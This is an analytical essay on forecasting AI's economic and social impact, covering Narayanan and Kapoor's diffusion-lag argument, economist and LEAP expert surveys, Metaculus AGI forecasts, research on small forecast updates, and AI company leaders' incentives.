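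Suppose that invention takes two years, product development one, adoption five and adaptation twelve, for a total of 20 years. If a surprise advance halves the time needed for invention, the full economic effect arrives after 19 years instead of 20. In practice, the steps overlap, which can make the delay longer. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from feedback between research and everyday use, whereas in *AI 2027* a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. If developers need to learn from users, slow adoption also slows invention.

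Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the argument to disappointing news. After GPT-5's release, they noticed a surge of interest in their essay and told the new readers that they might have misunderstood it. Their framework predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in it. In Bayesian terms, a strong new model is about as likely whether society changes slowly or fast, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a forecast about society should hardly change.

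The record of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gives this view some support. In 2021 he published an essay on what AI would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about social effects were mostly not even right about the direction of change, which Kokotajlo conceded. One essay is a small sample, but the comparison is unusually clean because the same person made both sets of predictions at the same time.

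### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

The two have conceded more about recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In their 2025 guide, they argued that it would not lead to superintelligence because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems themselves. They also thought the field was nowhere close to achieving it. Even then, they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

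By July 2026 this exception, previously in a footnote, was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement made future effects unlike past ones. He also said that he was not very worried about this. He thinks no milestone that companies can reach in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, although he expects future jobs to be radically different.

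In November, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan announced a nonprofit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they still maintain that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's economic and social effects more than capabilities will. But they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the first item on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

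That result is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, because agents can greatly speed up a laboratory while people still choose the problems and judge the answers. But the result suggests that a company that needs no human researchers is further away than the speed-up alone implies.

Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They think the next question should be how to test drugs faster. The lag in their theory therefore depends partly on policy, and anyone who uses the theory to make a forecast has to predict how quickly governments and professions will remove the obstacles.

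### What economists and other groups forecast

Many economists also expect a lag. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

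Participants first assigned probabilities to three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day jobs of this kind, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, compresses years of research into months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counts even if nobody has adopted it, but only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

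On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. They then forecast the economy, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The labour-force participation rate in the table is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was about 62% at the time of the survey. The growth figures are annual averages for 2045 to 2049.

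| Group (median forecast) | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid scenario | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation in 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% |

Karger and colleagues summarise the expert groups' combined growth forecast for the rapid scenario as about 4% a year. That is close to the US average from 1951 to 1973, so on these forecasts even AI that outperforms people at most tasks would produce a boom similar to one the US has already had. The fall in labour force participation would be large, at seven percentage points in the rapid scenario. Economists expect participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, mainly because the population is ageing,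 so AI accounts for about four of the seven points. Karger and colleagues equate those four points to roughly 10 million jobs.

When economists explained why powerful technology would add so little to growth, they most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, and gave electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and falling immigration.

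The groups differ more over policy than over growth. Among the economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported both targeted programmes, such as retraining, and broad ones, such as a universal basic income. The public's growth forecasts were close to everyone else's, so expecting faster growth can't alone explain why it wanted stronger measures.

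These are the considered views of a small, self-selected group. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and the economists who took part were on average younger, and more often European, than those invited. Reweighting the economists' answers to correct for experience and region changed the results little.

### Where the experts disagree

Two people can disagree about economic growth in 2050 because they expect different AI capabilities or because they expect different effects from the same capabilities. Karger and colleagues separated these two sources of disagreement with a variance decomposition. It calculates how much of the forecasts' variance, or spread around their average, comes from differences between AI scenarios and how much would remain if everyone assumed the same scenario.

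The working paper illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40% probability and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise, which averages 4.4%. Forecaster B gives it a 10% probability and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise, which averages about 2.8%. If B accepted A's probability, B's forecast would rise to about 3.8%, closing two thirds of the gap. If B instead accepted A's growth figures and kept the 10% probability, the gap would widen slightly. Their forecasts therefore differ mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

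Most economists agreed that the rapid scenario was unlikely, and the middle half of them gave it a probability between about 7% and 20%. They were much less sure what its economic effects would be. The median economist's range for growth in 2050 under that scenario ran from 1% to 7%, and their combined forecasts gave about a 14% chance that labor force participation would fall below 45%. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

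The economists in the survey assumed an AI that surpasses people at most tasks and still forecast that more than half of adults would be in the labour force 20 years later. This contradicts a common account of the debate. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026), a personal blog post, argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will eventually be able to do everything a person can, and that anyone who thinks it will must conclude that no jobs will remain for people.

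However, the decomposition probably understates the disagreement about capabilities, because its scenarios describe AI in 2030 while the long-run forecasts concern 2050. Two economists who agree about 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, and the method would count that difference as a disagreement about economic effects. Economists may also disagree about which tasks AI still can't do when it can do "most tasks", and those few tasks may determine whether people keep their jobs.

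The survey also allows a rough estimate of how much capability news should change an economic forecast. Suppose that the typical economist responds to news by raising the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50%, a very large increase. If the medians are treated as averages and the forecasts for the other scenarios stay the same, expected growth in the late 2040s rises from 2.5% to about 2.9%. An AI expert who drew the same conclusion about AI from the news would raise their growth forecast by correspondingly more, because AI experts expect the rapid scenario to add at least twice as much growth.

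### Trials on real work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares benchmark scores with how well AI models do the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. Staff gave models some of their regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard they expect of a colleague. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The researchers note that benchmarks make AI look closer to doing a whole job partly because their designers often aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than compare models with people.

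A second round followed in November. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

These trials support the lag less than they first appear to, because they show a limit on capabilities. Models can't yet do the job, but a better model may be able to without any firm changing its habits. The best score rose by 17 points in about three weeks, if the two rounds are comparable. The trials do support the narrower claim that benchmark news overstates what AI can do at work. Narayanan and Kapoor's larger claim, that change will stay slow even when AI can do the work, remains untested wherever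 AI falls short of an employer's standard.

Reliability is a problem even on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers led by Kelly (2026) compiled 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Small error rates add up in long tasks. If each step of a 20-step job succeeds 97% of the time and nobody corrects the errors, the whole job succeeds only about 54% of the time. Firms can add checks to catch the mistakes, but the checks take time to design and run, which is one reason adoption is slow.

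### Productivity, use and jobs

The effect of AI on the US economy as a whole is still hard to see. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. A rapid transformation of work should eventually raise this rate sharply. The lack of a sharp rise so far is evidence against a transformation already being under way, but it is weaker evidence about the next few years, because models still fall short of employers' standards on many tasks, and companies may take years to learn to use them for the others.

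People who expect faster change point to how quickly AI has spread. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a capability is not the same as using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who consulted a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures predate the agents of 2026, so they are useful evidence that early adoption can be shallow but a weaker guide to how people use AI now.

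Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI differs from earlier technologies in one important way, which is how quickly a new capability can reach users. People who adopted the internet in the 1990s first had to buy a computer and wait for better connections, whereas an AI company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of users at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that it feels much faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use the latest tool.

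AI companies' revenue is somewhat better evidence of adoption than the number of users, because a paying customer has actually decided to adopt AI. But a firm may pay to experiment with AI for years without changing how it works. Fast revenue growth is therefore stronger evidence against slow adoption than against slow adaptation, the step Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take longest.

Employment among young workers is the hardest evidence to reconcile with a lag. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the same authors put the gap at 19%. Hiring may respond sooner than productivity because a manager can leave a junior post empty without reorganising the firm. If AI caused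 the gap, one painful social effect has arrived well before the general transformation economists expect.

The cause is uncertain. Humlum and Vestergaard, also cited by Karger and colleagues, found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. Other research found that wages in exposed sectors had not fallen and that the mix of occupations was broadly stable. The Danish result is the strongest evidence against the explanation that AI replaced junior staff, since firms that don't use AI can hardly have replaced anyone with it, though they might have hired less because they expected to use it soon.

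### AI that speeds up its own adoption

The history of electricity may be a poor guide to AI if AI can do the work of installing itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory or train its staff, an AI system that worked as a capable employee could read a firm's procedures, connect its old software and teach its colleagues. A firm could take it on much as it would a new recruit, and a new company staffed mainly by AI would have little to reorganise. In the invented example above, halving the time for invention alone saved one year out of 20, but if AI halved the time for all four steps, it would save ten.

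In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told economists and officials at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund to expect significant and rapid change because AI had begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously (Clark, 2026, reprinted in *Import AI 477*). Anthropic writes that AI able to build itself could do enormous good in science and healthcare, though it might also raise the risk of people losing control of AI. Faster discovery would matter, but a drug still has to go through trials, and a new scientific result is only the first of the four steps.

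Some people who expect AI to transform AI research do not expect it to produce a general worker. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but will not make the models dramatically different in nature. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he notes that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

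The economists' survey only partly addresses the idea of AI as a worker. Participants assumed that AI could do most of people's work as cheaply and reliably as they do, but justified their modest forecasts largely with precedents in which people had to do all the work of adoption themselves. Regulation, energy shortages and customers' distrust would slow adoption even if AI were a very capable employee. A shortage of staff who know how to use AI might not slow it, because AI could do the work those staff would have done.

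A forecaster can take both arguments seriously. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil has a median date of 2040 for full automation but also sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. News could change Erdil's 20% without moving his median, and that change might matter more to a government or a pension fund than the median does.

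### An observation that would separate the two views

To help settle the dispute, researchers could measure how long organisations take to hand a task over to AI once it meets the employer's standard, at a lower cost than a person and with similar reliability. They could then repeat the measurement for later tasks and models. Further benchmark records can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect them. Slow productivity growth can't settle it either while AI still fails at much of the work.

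If adoption depends mainly on institutions, these delays should remain long even as models improve, and should be longest where the law requires a person to take responsibility. If AI can do much of the work of adoption, the delays should shrink with each generation of models, even in firms that were slow to use earlier ones. Researchers could start from Epoch's November trial, in which two Claude models analysed a data centre to the standard of a contractor. They would need many such tasks from different industries, because a small research group that studies AI is likely to adopt it faster than a hospital.

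Productivity growth is a second way to test this view. The economists in the survey expect AI to raise the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about half as much by 2030 as information technology did in the late 1990s, when it added roughly 0.65 percentage points a year. If productivity growth rose by several times 0.65 points soon after reliable AI workers went on sale, the historical precedents would have been a poor guide to AI. If it instead stayed near its present rate for five years after they became available, the case that AI speeds up its own adoption would be much weaker.

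## The view that forecasts should move in small steps

Trend forecasters sometimes move a predicted date by years after a single evaluator's report. People who learned to forecast in tournaments tend to distrust such large revisions. They start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past, and then adjust their estimate often, but usually only slightly. This approach is compatible with either fast or slow AI progress.

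Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that the record on a benchmark will rise by at least ten points in the next three months. On similar benchmarks this has happened in about one three-month period out of five, so she starts at 20%. She might move to 25% after a rumour of a new model, and to 35% once a release date is confirmed. Someone who ignored the base rate might start at 70% because of the rumour and have to lower that estimate when the release is delayed.

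### What a forecasting tournament measured

The main evidence for this approach comes from questions about world politics. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for events such as a president leaving office by a certain date, and could change them any time until the question closed. The main analysis covers 515 people and 481 questions, about half of which closed within 81 days.

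The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. The score for a question was an average over the days it was open, so it paid to change a forecast as soon as the news justified it.

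They also measured how often people entered a new probability, how large the changes were, and how often people re-entered their old number. Someone who starts at 25%, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has made two changes, averaging 28 percentage points. The researchers split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured these habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 splits. A lucky run on a few questions therefore couldn't create the link between habits and accuracy.

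The average participant entered two forecasts per question and changed the probability by 20 points at a time. When the researchers divided people at the median for both habits, those who made small, frequent changes were clearly the most accurate:

| Typical changes | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
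| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

Superforecasters entered about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points on average. People who often re-entered an old forecast were slightly less accurate, so stubbornness doesn't explain the advantage of small changes.

### Why small changes go with accuracy

Forecasters wouldn't improve just by making every revision smaller. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated people's forecasts as if every change had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller changes made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while changes 20% to 30% larger made them 0.3% better. About 65% of participants would have scored better with larger changes, and only 25% with smaller ones.

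Small revisions were mostly a sign that a person's first forecast was already more accurate than others' and needed less correction. People who revised frequently began no more accurate than anyone else, but their final forecasts were more accurate.

An experiment within the tournament supports the emphasis on base rates. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training in calculating base rates, combining several sources and revising forecasts after news. Although nobody told the trained participants to make small changes, their changes were 12% smaller than those of untrained participants, and their accuracy was 8% to 10% better. The researchers estimate that smaller changes account for 29% of the improvement, with a range from 9% to 55%. The random assignment provides strong evidence that the training improved accuracy, but the evidence that it did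 so by making changes smaller is weaker, because the researchers didn't assign the size of the changes.

Another test in the same study measured whether forecasts moved too much overall. A forecaster who starts close to 0% or 100% implies that little news is still to come, so her forecast shouldn't move much before the question closes. By this standard the average participant moved too much, and only people who made small changes moved by about the right amount. This may be consistent with the finding that most people should have made larger changes, since forecasters can swing back and forth on weak news and still finish short of where the evidence points.

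### How far the finding applies to AI

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in settings where large shifts are common, such as clinical drug trials, in which a few highly informative results arrive at long intervals. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic was closer to a trial result than to ordinary political news, because it disclosed months of private data at once. A forecaster who had been making small updates could reasonably have made a large one that week. But the tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis, and small changes were also associated with accuracy on questions where the status quo didn't last.

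AGI also has no obvious base rate, because nobody has built it. Forecasters who compare it with earlier technologies will start with a later date than those who compare it with the steady growth in time horizons. Participants in the tournament found out within months how good their starting points were, but forecasters of AGI may wait decades. Small steps correct a bad starting point slowly. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance when the evidence supports 60%, and who moves by two points a month, needs more than two years to reach 60%.

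Crowds are usually well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Tournament forecasters have a less reassuring record on AI than on politics, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most.

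### How LEAP's panel revised its forecast of AI's impact

LEAP can show how the same people changed their forecasts as news arrived. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes monthly surveys of what experts and the public believe about AI and why. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. At its launch the panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. Panellists give numerical forecasts and explain them in writing, and the institute can later check many of the forecasts against what happened.

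Most surveys cover a new subject, so they don't show how opinions change. For the first time, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey, held in summer 2025. The question asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level ranking of technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is a technology of the epoch, such as the rise of humans.

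Panellists divided 100% among the levels, which gives each of them an expected level, the average weighted by their probabilities. The table shows the means for people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

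Moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level would raise the mean by 0.20. This is a modest revision for nine months in which companies released Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it changed which level people thought most likely. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

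Some participants also changed their forecasts by more than the average did. While 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. These are big revisions, since a single level on the scale separates credit cards from electricity. The average changed only slightly, partly because participants moved in opposite directions.

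The gap between the means of experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. One would expect this if both groups started with different priors and learned from the same news. The public hardly moved, so its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The public may have heard less of the news or thought it mattered less for society.

The small revisions don't show that the panel treated AI as an ordinary technology, because its forecast was already far from what history alone would suggest. If the names of the levels are roughly accurate, a technology of the millennium should appear in about 1.5% of 15-year periods. By spring 2026, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10, or 35% in total. People ask about AI because it already seems important, so it makes sense to start above 1.5%.

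The LEAP results also don't show that panellists followed the tournament method. In the tournament, people could revise a forecast on any day, and superforecasters did so about five times per question. LEAP recorded only two answers, nine months apart. A panellist might have moved up two levels after one model and down one after another, but the survey would show only a rise of one level. The mean also treats all levels as equally far apart. If each level represents several times the impact of the one below, as the comparison with earthquakes suggests, expected impact could have risen much more than the change of 0.20 implies.

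### Why LEAP's AGI question gives late dates

The 2026 survey also asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which they expected this to happen, assuming it does. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and the system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

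The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The typical expert therefore thinks AGI is less likely than not by 2050. Someone who held all the median expert's views would put the overall chance of agreement at 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and at 50% only by the late 2050s.

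The word "every" delays the date as well. Suppose AI reaches the standard in programming in 2029, in most office jobs by 2035 and in the most difficult occupation in 2048. The answer to LEAP's question cannot be earlier than 2048, and may be later if a majority of panellists take time to agree. News that AI had mastered programming a year early would not change that answer unless it was also evidence about the most difficult occupation. The same news would bring forward the answer to a question about automated AI research by nearly the full year.

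LEAP's other answers suggest that low expectations of AI don't fully explain the late date. The median expert expected that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. Superforecasters expected this in 2028, and the public in 2037. So experts expected about 20 years to pass between AI doing a full day's programming and agreement that AGI exists. Part of that gap comes from work that is harder to automate and part from the strictness of the question, but the survey can't separate the two.

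The institute's summary uses more than one definition of AGI. A footnote defines it as a commercial system that exceeds the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard for each task than the 90th percentile, but the footnote doesn't require the system to meet that standard in every occupation. Quoting 2050 with the footnote's definition would attach the panel's date to a different milestone.

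### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at that time as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's forecast for the rapid scenario was 23%. The original report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and critics objected that the expected share of panellists choosing a scenario is not the probability that it happens.

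The difference can be large. Suppose a panellist expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 10% to choose it otherwise. If she gives rapid progress a probability p, the share she should expect is:

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

An answer of 23% then means p is about 16%. If she thinks the panel will be more divided, with 70% choosing "rapid" when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, the same answer means p is only 6%. The answer equals her probability only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. Some panellists probably also misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress, so nobody can confidently convert the average answer back into a probability.

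The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism of its wording, and *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Researchers on the project still defended the design. They argued that people may disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, and that a vote gives the institute an answer to score forecasts against. They also argued that asking about the group separates a stubborn panellist's own view from what his colleagues will conclude. The mistake, they said, had little effect on the report's main findings, which drew on several questions.

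The defence gives the institute a reason to ask about votes, but no reason not to ask for each person's own probability as well. Comparing the two answers would have shown how far people trusted the panel. The AGI question in 2026 partly solves the problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, although the answer still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel.

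Critics also thought that the slow scenario, which resembles the one in the economists' survey, described a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Making this the lowest option might lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought the scenario had already come true.

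*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the summary of a later survey. It objects to the word "bullish" for superforecasters' views on when AI will beat them at forecasting, and argues that the institute's full report was more nuanced than its blog post. Good Judgment promotes superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the dispute.

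### What later surveys add

Since the AGI survey, LEAP has asked more about the consequences of AI. From 16 June to 7 July 2026, panellists forecast health, wealth and happiness under slow and rapid AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The median expert also expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

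These answers imply how much a change in someone's expectations about AI should change their other forecasts. A person who held these views and moved ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would raise her forecast of life expectancy by one year and lower her forecast of annual deaths from the three diseases by 115,000. Her forecast of life satisfaction would barely change, because most groups expect it to be almost the same under slow and rapid progress.

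Percentage points are a poor measure of step size for rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes another 2026 survey, in which experts gave a 0.3% probability that AI would be involved in a catastrophe by 2030, and 2% by 2050. News with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise a probability of 0.3% to about 0.9%, a change of only 0.6 points that triples the estimated risk. The same news would raise a probability of 50% to 75%. A forecaster who ignored changes of less than one point would miss the increase from 0.3% to 0.9%.

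In September 2026 the institute also launched a dashboard on which several large language models forecast catastrophic risks from AI almost continuously. The models can revise their estimates far more often than a panel of busy experts, but frequent revisions help only if the models can distinguish informative news from noise.

### The Metaculus forecast from 2020 to 2026

Metaculus accepts new forecasts at any time, so it is more like the tournament than LEAP is. Barnett's question about the first "general AI system" opened on 23 August 2020. To qualify, a single system must be able to answer expert questions across many subjects, solve interview-level programming problems, assemble a complicated model car from instructions written for people, and pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which judges may send text, images and audio files.

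The table gives the median at several dates. The 2020 figure comes from the RAND review, the March 2026 figure from a copy of the Metaculus page saved by Longterm Wiki, and the others from Metaculus itself.

| Date of forecast | Median for general AI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | About 50 years |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | About 5 years |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
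| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 years |
| Mid-March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 years |
| After 10 November 2026 | April 2030 | About 3.4 years |

Most of the shift came before 2025. Since then the median has moved three and a half years later and then returned almost exactly to where it was, so comparing only the first and last of the recent figures would hide the movement. The late 2026 page for Barnett's question lists the AI Futures Project's November forecast among the factors that users think matter, but the snapshots can't show how much that forecast contributed. The number of forecasters also grew from about 1,500 in early 2025 to about 1,900 in late 2026, and newcomers can move a median even if nobody changes their mind.

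The definition only partly explains why this date is 20 years earlier than LEAP's. Metaculus requires robotic dexterity, which LEAP does not. But the Metaculus criteria are a short list of tests, with no limit on cost and no need to outperform professionals in every occupation or persuade a panel. The forecasters also differ. Metaculus users choose to forecast AI, while LEAP recruits economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI systems.

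A shift of several years in a median forecast looks smaller when expressed as a change in probability. In late October 2025, when the median was June 2033, the page for Anthony's related question showed a 25% chance of general AI by October 2028. If the probability rose evenly between those two dates, the crowd gave about a 33% chance of general AI by mid-April 2030. A year later it gave 50%, an increase of 17 percentage points, which is slightly less than the average tournament participant's single revision. Because the crowd had spread its probability thinly over many years, this moderate change moved the median by more than three years.

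## How AI companies and investors respond to new models

Company leaders and investors, unlike Metaculus users, can lose money when their forecasts turn out wrong. This gives them a reason to think carefully about new models. It also gives company leaders a reason to influence what everyone else expects.

### What company leaders know

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written several long essays on what new models imply. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he wrote that AI might be only one to two years away from building the next generation of AI by itself. He also contrasted public opinion, which swings back and forth, with the smooth progress he sees from inside the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he wrote that models could hardly program four years earlier and now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

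Leaders of an AI company usually know what a new model can do before its release. They see test results while the model is still in training, watch their staff use it before customers can, and know how much computing power the next one will get. They also hear about failed experiments, which companies seldom publish. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed more about AI's effect on its research in the private version of its risk report than in the public one. Leaders whose forecasts don't change when a model is released may therefore have changed them months earlier.

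This advantage helps with only part of what people want to forecast. A chief executive may know little more than an outsider about rivals' unreleased models. He sees how much customers pay and what they use AI for, but he learns more from this about early adopters than about hospitals or courts.

### What they gain from being believed

A forecast of rapid progress can help a company raise money, recruit researchers and sell long contracts, and warnings can help it too. In June Amodei proposed mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Quartz read the January essay as partly a positioning statement. The headline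 of the Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* calls Amodei's fears convenient because they would crush his competition.

A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it, though it may still be true. Suppose a leader would call his next model a breakthrough with a probability of 0.9 if it was one and 0.6 if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so someone who thought a breakthrough 30% likely should move only to 39%. Suppose he would also call his own model inferior to a rival's with a probability of 0.3 if it was inferior and 0.02 if it wasn't. The ratio is 15, so someone who thought the model 30% likely to be inferior should move to 87%.

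AI company leaders who admit that a rival's model is better may lose customers, so they have little reason to say so unless it is true. A promise that their next model will overtake the rival's is much weaker evidence, because they have a reason to make that promise whether or not they believe it.

### The call to slow down and the lawsuit

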